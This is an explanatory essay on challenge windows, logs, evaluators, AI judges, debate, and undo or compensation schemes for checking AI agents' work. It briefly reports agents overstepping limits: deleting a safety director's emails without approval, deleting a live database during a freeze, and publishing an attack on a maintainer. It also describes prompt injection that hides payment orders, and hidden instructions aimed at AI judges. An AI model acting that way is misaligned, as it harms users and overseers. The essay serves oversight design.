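A few agent tasks have an exact test. If an agent writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a computer can check every step, although someone still has to confirm that the proof is of the intended theorem. If an agent moves customer records to a new database, a program can confirm that each record arrived exactly once and that no balance changed. A company can require such tests before it accepts the work and use a challenge window only for what the tests can't check, such as whether two records belong to the same person.

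### Challenges in name only

Some rollups have a challenge window, a dispute contract and published rules, but outsiders can't use them. On 24 October 2026, L2BEAT listed BOB with about \$75 million and a required bond of zero. Only one entity could propose results or challenge them. BOB's outdated program, mentioned earlier, also couldn't resolve any dispute correctly.

BOB used a different proof system until 16 September 2026, when an upgrade returned it to this restricted one. The same upgrade cut the time on each side's clock from 3.5 days to 12 hours. Until someone repairs the system, BOB's users have to trust its operator to be honest, much as OP Mainnet's users did before June 2024.

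L2BEAT's *Settlus* showed the same zero bond and single permitted challenger on 30 October 2026, but that chain held only about \$890. Kroma, a third example, shut down in June 2025, and L2BEAT's *Kroma* still listed the chain's proof system as not fully functional on 18 October 2026. One of the system's two ways of proving a fault didn't use the transaction data on Ethereum, so a watcher with all the public data could still have been unable to rely on it in a dispute.

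A zero bond may be harmless when the operator is the only proposer, since users already have to trust it. But the system still looks like optimistic verification to anyone who checks only whether a challenge window exists. A company would have the same problem if its complaints form went straight to the vendor whose agent made the mistake. A buyer should ask who can open a dispute, what the vendor would lose, and when someone last took a test dispute to a ruling on the current version of the system.

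### The people behind the code

In these cases, people with special powers changed a rollup's proof system or its outcome at least six times: on OP Mainnet in 2024, on Scroll in 2025 and 2026, on BOB in December 2025 and September 2026, and on Celo in April 2026. No outside challenger overturned a false result in any of them. Challengers may still have deterred attacks, which may also explain the lack of challenges on Arbitrum. But the clearest benefit of the waiting period so far is that it gives trusted people time to find and repair faults.

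Nomad's users would have been safer if one competent person had been able to stop all payments in the first few minutes. But emergency powers carry risks that depend on what the holder can do. Someone who can only pause withdrawals can freeze money but can't steal it, while someone who can replace the contract can change any rule, including who gets paid. BOB's operators can replace the contract instantly, so users can't leave before an upgrade they distrust. Kroma's Security Council could overrule any challenge and delete any result.

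L2BEAT's standard for a security council is at least eight members, with more than 75% needed to approve an action. This makes both abuse and a quick response harder. One solution is to let a single person pause the system, while anything that moves money or changes the rules requires the full council.

The same division would suit the company with the customer database. Any account manager could stop the agent and keep its recent edits from becoming final, because a false alarm would waste only a few hours. Restarting the agent or approving a disputed edit would require both the data manager and a second person who doesn't work for the vendor.

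## Who decides when the dispute is about the quality of the work?

Re-running an agent can't settle whether it should have merged the two Maria Lopez records, so someone has to judge the quality of the work. A company could write a rule in advance and check a log against it, put the question to a vote, appoint an evaluator, or ask an AI model to decide. A rule leaves the least to judge once a dispute starts, and a model that reads arguments leaves the most.

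In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) call a policy objective if a program can check it and subjective if someone has to interpret it. "Never send money to account 183509" is objective, while "never send money to people I don't like" is subjective. Some policies can be either, depending on what the system records. A ban on closing accounts without the customer's permission is objective if the software stores each permission as a data entry that names the account. If the permission appears only in a chat, someone has to read it and decide what the customer meant.

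### A rule checked against a log

Hua and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a system for objective disputes. Before anyone uses an agent, its provider registers a set of promises on a blockchain. Each promise consists of a program that checks a log for violations, settings such as a list of permitted email recipients, and a fixed payout backed by a deposit. The blockchain holds hashes of the program and its settings, so the provider can't weaken a promise later without detection.

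While the agent works, its harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) records every tool call. If $T_n$ is the $n$th record and $H$ is a hash function, the fingerprint of the log so far is

$$h_n = H\big(h_{n-1} \,\|\, H(T_n)\big),$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier record. The harness signs each new fingerprint and sends it to the user as a checkpoint. It also signs a checkpoint announcing each call before the call runs, and waits until the user's software has stored it, so the provider can't let the agent act and then leave the action out of the log. The provider keeps the log itself, which may contain private data, but it can't alter anything that the user's latest checkpoint covers without the change showing.

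A user who finds a violation files a claim and posts a bond, normally within 30 days of the end of the session. The provider then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the checkpoints and runs the registered program. If the program finds a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it doesn't, the provider receives the bond. If the log is missing, late or altered, the verifier rules against the provider as if the program had found a violation.

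This last rule may be the most useful part of the design. A customer with a complaint normally depends on evidence held by the company it is complaining about, and that company benefits if the evidence disappears. A firm could put the same deadline in an ordinary vendor contract, without a blockchain.

Hua and colleagues tested how many violations such rules catch on three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, such as orders to send them money. In τ³-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop, and in ClawsBench an agent does office tasks. For the last two, the researchers also tried a harness that recorded more, including the user's permission as a separate entry.

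| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with original records | Caught with fuller records | False alarms with original records | False alarms with fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | not tested | 16 of 194 | not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |

Overall, the rules caught 63.6% of the runs with violations, or 79.8% with fuller records if AgentDojo's result stays the same. The false-positive rates were 6.7% and 7.4%, respectively. AgentDojo raised both detection rates considerably, because it supplied 60% of the violating runs and a list of permitted destinations is enough to expose most of its attacks. An agent that edits customer records is more like the agents in τ³-bench, where the original records exposed fewer than one violation in five. Customers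 there gave consent in ordinary sentences, which the rules couldn't parse.

Because most sessions contain no violation, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If 1% of sessions contain a violation and the overall rates for fuller records apply, then out of 10,000 sessions the rules would flag about 80 of the 100 real violations and about 730 harmless sessions. A user who filed a claim for each flagged session would be wrong about nine times in ten and would still get paid, because the verifier runs the same program. In one harmless AgentDojo run, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and typed her address in the request. The rule flagged the email because her address wasn't on the structured list of recipients.

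Some of these errors may be in the answer key. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three AI models decided by majority vote which runs contained a violation, and they agreed with human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

The team also considered whether its rules could have caught nine real incidents. In one, an agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails after losing the instruction to wait for approval. A rule could have flagged each deletion if the agent had used a dedicated email-deletion tool. If it had run a general computer command instead, the log would show that nobody had approved the command, but not which emails it deleted. In another, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and no rule of this kind could decide whether the article was defamatory.

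A rule against merging records with different dates of birth would have settled the Maria Lopez case. It would also penalise a correct merge where someone had mistyped a date of birth, and it would miss a wrong merge of two women whose records had no date of birth. The company can add a rule after each dispute, but a person will still need to decide the first case of every new kind of error.

### A vote on what happened

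UMA is a blockchain protocol whose "optimistic oracle" supplies programs with facts about the outside world that they can't access directly. Its best-known user is Polymarket, where people bet on events such as elections. According to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), each market has a written rule for deciding its outcome, and the rule often names the sources to use. After the event, a proposer reports the outcome and posts a bond, and others have between two hours and two days to dispute the report.

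When someone first disputes a report on Polymarket, the report is discarded and the question is asked again. A later dispute can lead to a vote by holders of UMA's tokens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the vote's length at 48 to 96 hours. The vote uses a commit-reveal protocol, so voters can't copy each other's ballots. Those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

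Disputes are rare on Polymarket, where Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 among 159,447 proposals, or 1.0%. UMA (2025) reports a 1.8% rate across its whole oracle and says that over 80% of disputes arise because someone reported an outcome too early. That leaves about 0.4% of proposals with a dispute about accuracy. This is better evidence of accuracy than the similarly low dispute rate for YouTube's copyright claims, because anyone who bet on the true outcome would lose money by letting a false one stand. UMA also says its voters always converge on the truth in prediction markets, but their vote defines the official answer, so that claim needs an outside check.

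In 2025, people traded over \$200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, report that some traders called this a suit, while others disagreed because he wore no tie or the pieces didn't match. People proposed and disputed both answers, and the vote ended in "No". Traders who had bet on "Yes" complained that a few token holders controlled the vote, which UMA's co-founder denied. Everyone had seen the same photographs, so more evidence would not have settled the dispute.

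The same problem arose in a larger market in June 2026. *Polymarket's \$345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that the market's rule required.

When an answer is unclear, the voters' incentives become a problem. Suppose a voter earns $r$ for siding with the majority and loses $s$ for opposing it, and believes with probability $m$ that the majority will choose the wrong answer. Voting for the right answer earns $(1-m)r - ms$ on average, and voting for the wrong one earns $mr - (1-m)s$. The difference is

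$$(1-2m)(r+s),$$

which is positive only if $m$ is below one half. A larger penalty therefore doesn't make voters more truthful. It makes them more determined to guess what everyone else will say. As the survey *SoK* (2025) explains, this usually works because the truth is the obvious answer for everyone to agree on. Whether Zelenskyy's jacket was part of a suit had no such answer.

Voters might then look to the public statements of the largest token holders, which the secret ballot doesn't hide. When *SoK* was written, the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 controlled over 65%, enough to pass a result. Those holders may also have bets on the outcome. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

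Polymarket can also clarify a rule before anyone argues over it. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators, almost as many as the disputes. Most came after the question opened but before anyone proposed an answer. A company could do the same by telling its vendor what counts as a dormant account before the agent closes any more. The company would struggle to use UMA's vote, though, because it would have to show its customers' records to strangers.

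### UMA's AI proposer

In June 2025, UMA announced a trial of the Optimistic Truth Bot, an AI system that proposes answers. One part of the bot chose a method for each question, such as searching the web or writing code to fetch a price. Another part checked the answer for signs that it was made up and could send the question back. The bot ran alongside the human proposers and posted its answers on social media, but did not submit them to the oracle.

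After more than 3,000 markets, the bot's accuracy was about 78%. It was 95% on markets that ended in a plain yes or no, and 99.3% on sports results and asset prices. It was only 72% on questions about how often a speaker would use a certain word, because the bot had to find a recording and count from a poor transcript.

UMA compares the bot's 78% with the 98.2% of human proposals that nobody disputed, but the two figures measure different things, since a wrong human proposal counts as a success if nobody disputes it. UMA attributes much of the bot's shortfall to caution, because it avoids claims it can't fully defend. Waiting too long only delays a market. Still, the bot's error rate of one in 20 on plain yes-or-no questions is far above the one in 250 human proposals disputed for accuracy. If the bot had replaced the human proposers at that point, watchers would have had many more errors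 to catch. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the same trial would probably go better now.

### An appointed evaluator

A vote is slow and expensive for a small job, so some systems for trade between AI agents appoint a single evaluator. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, run by the company Virtuals, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent sign an agreement, and the protocol holds the payment and the finished work in escrow. An evaluator, usually another AI agent, then decides whether the work meets the agreement. If it does, the seller gets the money; otherwise, the buyer gets it back. ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from March 2026, has the same three roles.

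This can handle subjective work, but everything depends on the evaluator. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, describe four ways to corrupt the process:

- The seller bribes the evaluator to approve bad work.
- An attacker registers many fake evaluators, so that the system is likely to pick one of them.
- The same person secretly runs both the seller and the evaluator.
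- An attacker sees an evaluator's appointment on its way to the blockchain and gets a dishonest one appointed first.

The survey bases these on the protocols' designs, so they are weaknesses that someone could exploit and say nothing about how often anyone has.

Mao and colleagues suggest that evaluators post bonds, which they would lose for misconduct. Suppose a seller wants \$1,000 for worthless work, and a corrupt evaluator who approves it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing a \$500 bond and \$500 in future fees. The evaluator's expected loss is \$200, so any bribe between \$200 and \$1,000 leaves both better off. To prevent this, the evaluator would need to have over \$5,000 at stake, five times the price of the job.

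They also suggest randomly chosen committees. An attacker who controls 20% of a large pool of evaluators would have a majority on about 6% of five-member committees and 1% of eleven-member ones. If the attacker registers enough fake evaluators to control 40% of the pool, those figures rise to 32% and 25%. A committee therefore helps only if new identities are expensive, for example because each one needs its own bond.

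Taking an evaluator's bond for misconduct also requires someone to decide that the evaluation was wrong, which again raises the question of who judges quality. Operator lets people challenge the rulings too. The survey's other suggestion, to look for evaluators with unusual approval patterns, avoids judging individual cases. It would expose an evaluator that approves everything, but not one that takes a single large bribe.

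In the customer-database example, the data manager is an appointed evaluator with a conflict of interest, because the company keeps the vendor's deposit if the manager rules against the vendor. The two sides could agree on an outside evaluator before any dispute and pay them the same fee however they rule.

### A model as judge

An AI model can read a dispute in seconds and costs very little. Wen and colleagues tested how well five models judge disputes, using 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before the official decision. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers took the majority answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's final ruling on 89.6% of the questions, and the worst on 71.4%.

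The 89.6% measures agreement with the token holders, who may have been wrong. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the questions ended in "No", since a judge that always answered "No" would agree with the token holders on all of those. The models were told not to read later news but could still have done so, and some may have found the answer there.

The same data suggest that asking a model again is a poor form of appeal. Qwen Max, another of the models, disagreed with the official ruling on 28 questions. It was asked each of the 259 questions three times and varied its answer on only ten, so it gave the same answer every time on at least 18 of the 28.

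An appeal therefore needs to bring the judge something new. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market for questions that no outside event will settle, such as which AI model is better at a given task. Traders bet on the answer and submit evidence, which in this example consists of test questions with their correct answers. The market resolves once enough evidence accumulates, so someone has to keep out evidence that is false, irrelevant or repeated.

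A leading AI model accepts or rejects each item and gives its reasons, and then a challenge window opens. Anyone who disagrees can bid for the right to dispute the decision by offering a stake, and the winner must write a counter-argument. The same model then decides again, given its first decision and the counter-argument. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the platform keeps the stake.

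Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge "remains a centralized point of failure", though they expect better models to make fewer mistakes. The appeal gives the judge new arguments but doesn't remove any blind spot that caused the first error. A challenger could also hide instructions to the judge in the counter-argument.

They argue that the stake keeps out frivolous disputes, because a trader who has no reason to think the judge was wrong expects to gain nothing. That leaves out the trader's bets. If a challenger stakes $S$, earns a reward $w$ for winning, and makes a further $X$ on its bets when the ruling changes, a dispute pays if the chance of persuading the judge is above

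$$\frac{S}{S+w+X}.$$

With a \$100 stake and a \$5 reward, a neutral observer needs a better than 95% chance of winning to expect a profit from challenging a ruling. A trader with \$1,000 that depends on the ruling needs only a 9% chance, and may challenge it even when the judge was right. For a similar reason, Hossain and colleagues rejected having traders review each other's evidence, since the reviewers would have bets of their own.

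Someone who wants a wrong decision to stand could also win the auction by outbidding the honest challengers, then argue badly on purpose. Hossain and colleagues suggest limiting stakes to stop rich traders from dominating disputes. Letting several people submit counter-arguments would address the problem more directly.

### Debate between two models

In all of these schemes, the judge may have to read a great deal of work. In debate, two AI models argue over the work until they have narrowed their disagreement to something a person can check quickly. In the original proposal, from 2018, the honest model might have needed an impossibly large amount of computing to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates they call doubly efficient because both the honest model and the judge can do their parts with limited work.

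Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's plan is to search for studies, drop those with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Model A carries out the plan and writes down every step with its reasons. Model B reads the result and challenges one step as wrong, such as excluding a particular study. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier material it depends on. A wins if the step is correct, and otherwise B wins.

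One version of the debate finds the disputed step as rollups do, by repeatedly halving the range of steps that could contain it. But a person has to judge some of the steps in this debate, such as whether a study has a clear flaw.

Suppose the task has $T$ steps and no question to a person is longer than $l$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if people's answers are consistent, the honest side can always win with work proportional to $T\log T$, slightly more than doing the task itself. The judge's work is proportional to $l\log T$, and the number of questions to people does not depend on $T$. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

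Real people disagree, so a second theorem treats each answer as probabilistic. Model A might state that 75% of people would call a study flawed. The study then counts as flawed with 75% probability, decided by a random draw to which both models contribute a number so that neither controls the result. If B objects to the 75%, the judge asks a sample of people, and A wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

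This version needs the task to be robust. Let $M$ be the procedure, $x$ its input, and $O$ and $O'$ two groups of people whose answers differ slightly. The procedure has robustness $K$ if, for every $x$ and $O'$,

$$\big|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| < K\,\max_z\big|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\big|,$$

where $z$ ranges over the possible questions. In other words, if no single answer's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the outcome's probability shifts by less than $K$ points. An average of many opinions has a small $K$. A procedure that asks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd has a large one, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

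The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The number of human answers grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the task. But in the published protocol, a single objection requires about 20 million human answers when $K$ is 1, because the sample has to reveal errors as small as one part in 600 in A's stated probability. The proof's constants are probably far from the best possible, and a version checked in Lean has different ones. Still, for an agent's task with 1,000 steps, it would take much less work for one person to read everything. The theorem describes how the work required grows as tasks get very long.

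### Where agent tasks break the assumptions

Both theorems assume that a person with enough time could check the whole task step by step. The model can write the plan itself, as long as it also justifies the plan in steps that people could check. A literature review fits this assumption fairly well. An agent that chooses a website design because it looks right can't justify that choice in such steps. If capable models do work that people can't check even in principle, a dishonest debater may be able to quickly produce an argument that would take the honest one an impossibly long time to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

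Many agent tasks aren't robust either. If an agent pays 500 invoices and one large payment goes to a fraudster, the 499 correct payments don't make up for it. When $K$ is as large as $\sqrt{T}$, the number of human answers grows as fast as the task does, and the saving disappears.

The judge also needs the same information the agent had. The theory allows for answers from search engines and other tools, but it assumes they return the same answers when the judge consults them. A web page or a customer's balance may have changed since the agent looked, so the harness has to save what the agent saw.

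The debaters need to predict people's answers accurately, and those answers have to be right. A programmer who looks at one disputed line of code may miss a bug that comes from how the line interacts with a file they weren't shown. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate can still work when people answer some questions incorrectly, but their theorems don't cover that case.

The theorems also show that an honest strategy can win, but not that a trained model will follow it. This matters because people judge the debates only during training. Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust A's output unless B points out a flaw, which is optimistic verification with B as the only watcher.

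The Maria Lopez merge suits debate well if the evidence is in the records. Model A would list the matching name and postcode, model B would point to the two dates of birth, and the data manager could rule in a few seconds. But if neither record had a date of birth, and the only evidence was that the account manager had met both women, neither model could raise it.

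## What if the action takes effect before the window closes?

A rollup can make people wait a week because their money stays in its contract on Ethereum until the week is over. An agent that sends an email, pays an invoice or deletes a file usually does so within a second, so a watcher who objects six hours later is too late to prevent the action. The system can either delay the effect, for example by keeping the email in an outbox until the window closes, or let it happen and keep the means to undo it, such as a copy of the deleted file.

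Rollups can discard false balances, but they delay withdrawals. Similarly, the company with the customer database could let edits take effect at once but delay the letters those edits trigger.

### A delay that stopped seven withdrawals

Sovryn, a lending and trading service on the Rootstock blockchain, has a security system that waits 24 hours before paying a withdrawal request. Attackers struck Sovryn on 31 October and 1 November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Sovryn blocks seven withdrawals after attacks on DeFi protocol* (2026), which summarises Sovryn's report of 3 November, the team suspended lending and margin trading, then blocked two accounts with seven pending withdrawals. The withdrawals totalled 66,134 XUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar, and the money never left Sovryn's custody.

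Three transactions in the first attack took a net 604,575 XUSD, about nine times what the delay saved. The next day, an attacker took another 541,456 XUSD from a trading pool, although the team already knew that Sovryn was under attack. The delay worked on the withdrawals it held, but the attackers evidently had other ways to take money out.

Without a delay, noticing an attack may come too late to prevent the loss. White describes in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* how attackers took nearly all of a \$3.43 million fund within minutes. The fund's manager paused it 40 minutes after the first transactions. A one-hour hold on large withdrawals would have allowed that pause to stop the theft.

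### Undoing an action

The case for letting agents act first predates the current designs. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will carry it out. They compared this to baking, where tasting the cake tells you more than reading the recipe, but conceded that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Their system, GoEx, lets a language model act and lets the user undo the action afterwards.

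How well the undo button works depends on what the agent changed. For files, GoEx restores earlier versions with Git, and it confines the agent to one directory. For calls to outside services, it looks up the reversing call in a table, or asks the model to write one if the table has no entry. It then records whether the reversal worked, so the model should get each kind of call wrong only once. Because that one mistake could do serious harm, developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves.

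GoEx can undo a database change in two ways. The model can write a reverse operation, which GoEx first tests on a small imitation of the database, or GoEx can leave the transaction open until the user confirms it or rolls it back. An open transaction makes the undo reliable, but Patil and colleagues note that other users may have to wait for it to finish. With a 24-hour window, one pending edit could hold up everyone else's work for a day, so a company would do better to save the old version of each record and let work continue.

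Some actions can't be undone. GoEx can save a copy of an email before deleting it, but it can't take back an email that somebody has already read. For these actions, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can reach. A user might let an agent order pizza and risk a delivery to the wrong address, but give it no access to their bank. This limits the worst case even when nobody is watching the agent.

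### Holding back only what can't be undone

An agent often mixes both kinds of action in one task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the system can cancel the hotel and the car, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email.

Atomix puts a small piece of software, called an adapter, between the agent and each tool. The adapter assigns every action to one of three classes:

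- Reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, happen immediately. If the task fails, Atomix cancels them in reverse order, starting with the latest.
- Bufferable actions, such as writing a local file, wait in a temporary area and take effect when the whole task is settled.
- Irreversible actions, such as an email or a bank transfer, wait at a gate. The agent receives a message saying that the action is queued and carries on.

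The researchers tested the gate by having agents try to send 500 emails that should not have gone out, because the task had failed, timed out, relied on outdated information, lost to an alternative plan, or been vetoed.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undoing actions afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with emails in the wrong class | 300 |

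All the methods delivered all 500 valid emails. Two older methods also stopped every invalid one after programmers set them up specifically for email, so the advantage of Atomix is mainly that it needs less code for each tool. Atomix recovered from faults about as well as restoring a saved state did. When faults struck 30% of tool calls in simulated customer-service tasks, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and the saved-state method finished 16. The gate distinguishes Atomix from the saved-state method, but the last row of the table shows that the gate is useless if someone has put an action in the wrong class.

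Atomix also checks only whether the task behind an email has gone wrong in a way that software can detect, not whether the email is a good idea, so a polite letter to the wrong Maria Lopez would pass. But Atomix allows a further check before the gate opens, and that check could be a challenge window. The letter would stay in the queue for 24 hours, where watchers could read it, and an objection would delete it before anyone received it.

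Holding actions until the window closes doesn't work for every task. If the agent writes to ask a customer which of two addresses is correct, holding the message for a day also delays the answer by a day. And when a task includes two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email, the first can go through and the second can then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no system layered on top of the tools can prevent this, because mail servers and most online services offer no way to ensure that two actions either both happen or both don't.

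### Recourse: paying for what recovery misses

An undo can also be partial. A company may restore a deleted table from last night's backup and still lose this morning's orders. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) proposed a system called Recourse to pay for the losses that remain after an undo. The proposal was a response to incidents like one in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

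Recourse also divides actions into three classes. Reversible actions need no compensation, because the agent's own system can fully undo them. Compensable actions can cause a limited, measurable loss that money can make good. Excluded actions include leaking data, making irreversible transfers and anything with physical effects. No one can size a payout for these in advance, so the agent either needs explicit approval or can't take them at all.

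Before the agent takes a compensable action, its operator registers a contract

$$\kappa = (a, x, \rho, L, P, B, S, \Delta),$$

which fixes the type of action $a$, the resources $x$ that it may touch, the recovery procedure $\rho$, the losses covered $L$, the payout formula $P$, the bond $B$, the evidence required $S$ and the deadlines $\Delta$. If any of these is too vague for a program to check, the agent may not act under the contract.

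Suppose an agent has permission to delete old rows in one part of a customer database and deletes 2,000 rows too many. The recovery procedure restores 1,900 of them from a backup within 30 minutes. The other 100 were newer than the backup and are lost. If the contract pays \$5 for each lost row and \$10 for each minute of downtime, the claim is for \$800. The sample contract for this kind of database has a maximum payout of \$1,000 and a bond of \$10,000. With 300 lost rows and the same downtime, the formula would give \$1,800, and the company would bear the \$800 above the maximum.

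The claim can go through without a judge only if it meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | In the deletion example | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The action stayed within its scope | The rows were in the permitted part of the database | Excluded |
| The loss is of a covered, measurable kind | Someone can count the lost rows | Excluded |
| No excluded harm occurred | Nobody copied the data out | Excluded |
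| The evidence is strong enough | The database provider signed the records | Arbitration |
| Recovery took place as agreed | The backup was recent and the restore met its deadline | Arbitration |
| The formula gives a definite payout | Row count and downtime are both known | Arbitration |
| The bond covers the payout | At least \$1,000 is available | Arbitration |

If every condition holds, the claim goes to UMA's oracle, which opens a challenge window. The contract pays unless someone disputes the claim before the window closes. Unclear cases go to human arbitration.

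Unlike the window on the customer database, this one opens after the deletion, the recovery and the claim, and the agent keeps working throughout. Watchers can use it to stop a false claim for money but not the deletion, which has already happened.

Bindschaedler and colleagues grade evidence by who can vouch for it. At level L0, anyone can repeat the action from public data. At L1, the provider of the database or cloud service has signed the record. At L2, only the operator's own software has signed it, and at L3 the only evidence is the claimant's word. Only L0 and L1 qualify for the challenge window. This restriction is sensible because a watcher who sees only the operator's own record has no independent way to tell if it is false.

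### How much of the harm Recourse removed

The researchers simulated an agent working on a database, with deliberate faults, and counted each wrongly deleted row as one unit of harm. Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that checked permissions and restored what it could. A centralised escrow, in which one platform holds the deposit and applies the same payout rule, did equally well.

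One detailed run shows where the reduction came from:

| | Permissions and recovery only | Recourse or central escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the agent caused | 6,796 | 5,464 |
| Restored | 1,796 | 1,796 |
| Paid for from the bond | 0 | 1,198 |
| Left uncompensated | 5,000 | 2,470 |

Uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units, of which bond payments account for 1,198. The other 1,332 units are harm that never occurred because the contracts' admission rules kept the agent from taking some of the risky actions. A company could get that part of the benefit without a bond by giving its agent narrower permissions.

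Compensation also doesn't prevent harm. In this run, the agent still destroyed 3,668 units that recovery could not restore, and money covered about a third of them. A simulated policy of human approval initially let through less harm, 3,967 units, but it had no recovery or payout, so it left more uncompensated than Recourse did. Payment also may not reach everyone who is harmed. If the agent deletes Maria Lopez's order, the vendor pays the company, but she still doesn't have her parcel.

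The system depends heavily on watchers to challenge inflated claims. When some claimants inflated their claims and nobody challenged them, losses rose about fivefold, from 3,782 to 18,853 units. With an active challenger, the dispute process rejected every inflated claim. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that low-value claims may attract no challengers, because Recourse doesn't pay anyone to watch and a dispute is only worthwhile if the challenger is fairly sure of winning.

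A bond of ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of eight failures at once but fell 2,983 units short with bursts of 16. An agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the same mistake hundreds of times in an hour, so a bond sized for unrelated accidents could run out before it covers all the losses.

Outside the simulation, the team connected Recourse to a real database program, a code repository and an imitation cloud service, all on the team's own machines. The software produced signed records every time, but the team graded them all as L2 because nobody else could check them. Under Recourse's rules, none of those claims could have used the challenge window. Reaching L1 would require database and cloud companies to sign records of what agents do, which the current software doesn't support.

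Escrow limited losses as well as the blockchain did, so the reason to use a blockchain is distrust of the platform holding the deposit, which could refuse to pay, block disputes or lose the records. That may matter between strangers, but a company and its vendor can usually name an escrow agent they both accept. Escrow would also be cheaper for small claims. At the prices assumed in the paper, settling an undisputed claim on Ethereum costs about \$167 in gas, a sixth of the maximum payout in the example.

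### How long should the window be?

Software can find a false rollup result in seconds, but the challenge window lasts a week to allow for attackers who keep challenges off the chain. With an agent's work, most of the window gives people time to notice the error.

Suppose that a watcher who is looking has the same chance of noticing an error in every hour, and takes 12 hours on average. Detection time then follows an exponential distribution. If somebody is looking at a fraction $v$ of the edits and the average detection time is $m$, a window of length $W$ catches a share

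$$v\left(1 - e^{-W/m}\right)$$

of the errors.

| Window | Caught if somebody looks at every edit | Caught if somebody looks at half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 39% | 20% |
| 12 hours | 63% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 86% | 43% |
| 48 hours | 98% | 49% |
| 72 hours | 99.8% | 49.9% |

If the agent makes ten bad edits a day and somebody checks all of them, a 24-hour window lets through about 1.4 a day, and a 72-hour window lets through one every 40 days. If nobody checks half the edits, at least five bad ones a day get through, however long the window is.

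When the system holds actions back, waiting has a price. Base's *reducing canonical withdrawal delay* explains that a shorter wait frees the money of businesses that pay out withdrawals early, which lowers their fees. Let $k$ be the cost of delaying one action by an hour, $q$ the share of actions that are wrong, and $H$ the harm from a wrong one that gets through. An extra hour costs $k$ and prevents harm worth $(vqH/m)\,e^{-W/m}$ on average. The best window is the one at which these are equal:

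$$W^{*} = m \ln\frac{vqH}{km}.$$

Suppose a company sends letters to customers, 1% of the letters are wrong, each wrong one does \$500 of harm, and someone looks at 80% of the letters, with the same 12-hour average. If each hour of delay costs one cent per letter, the best window is 42 hours. At ten cents it is 14 hours, and above 33 cents no window is worth its cost, so the company should either send letters at once or have someone approve the risky ones first. The best window grows with the logarithm of the harm, so making the harm ten times worse adds only about 28 hours.

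If somebody looks at only 20% of the letters instead of 80%, the best window falls from 42 hours to 25 when delay costs one cent an hour. A company that discovers its staff aren't reading the queue should spend money on getting them to read it rather than on a longer window, which would delay every letter and catch few additional errors.

An average of 12 hours can also hide different patterns. For example, staff might spot 90% of errors after an average of four hours, while the other 10% are found only when a customer notices a parcel is missing, after an average of three and a half days. The overall average is still 12 hours. A 24-hour window would then catch 92% of errors, which is better than the simple model predicts, but a 72-hour window would catch only 96%, missing 17 times as many errors as estimated in the table.

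The company's records will probably make detection look faster than it is. If the true average is 12 hours but the log includes only errors reported within a 24-hour window, the logged average will be about eight hours. A manager who used that figure would expect the window to catch 95% of errors when it actually catches 86%. Recording complaints that arrive after the deadline, even if it is too late to act on them, would correct this.

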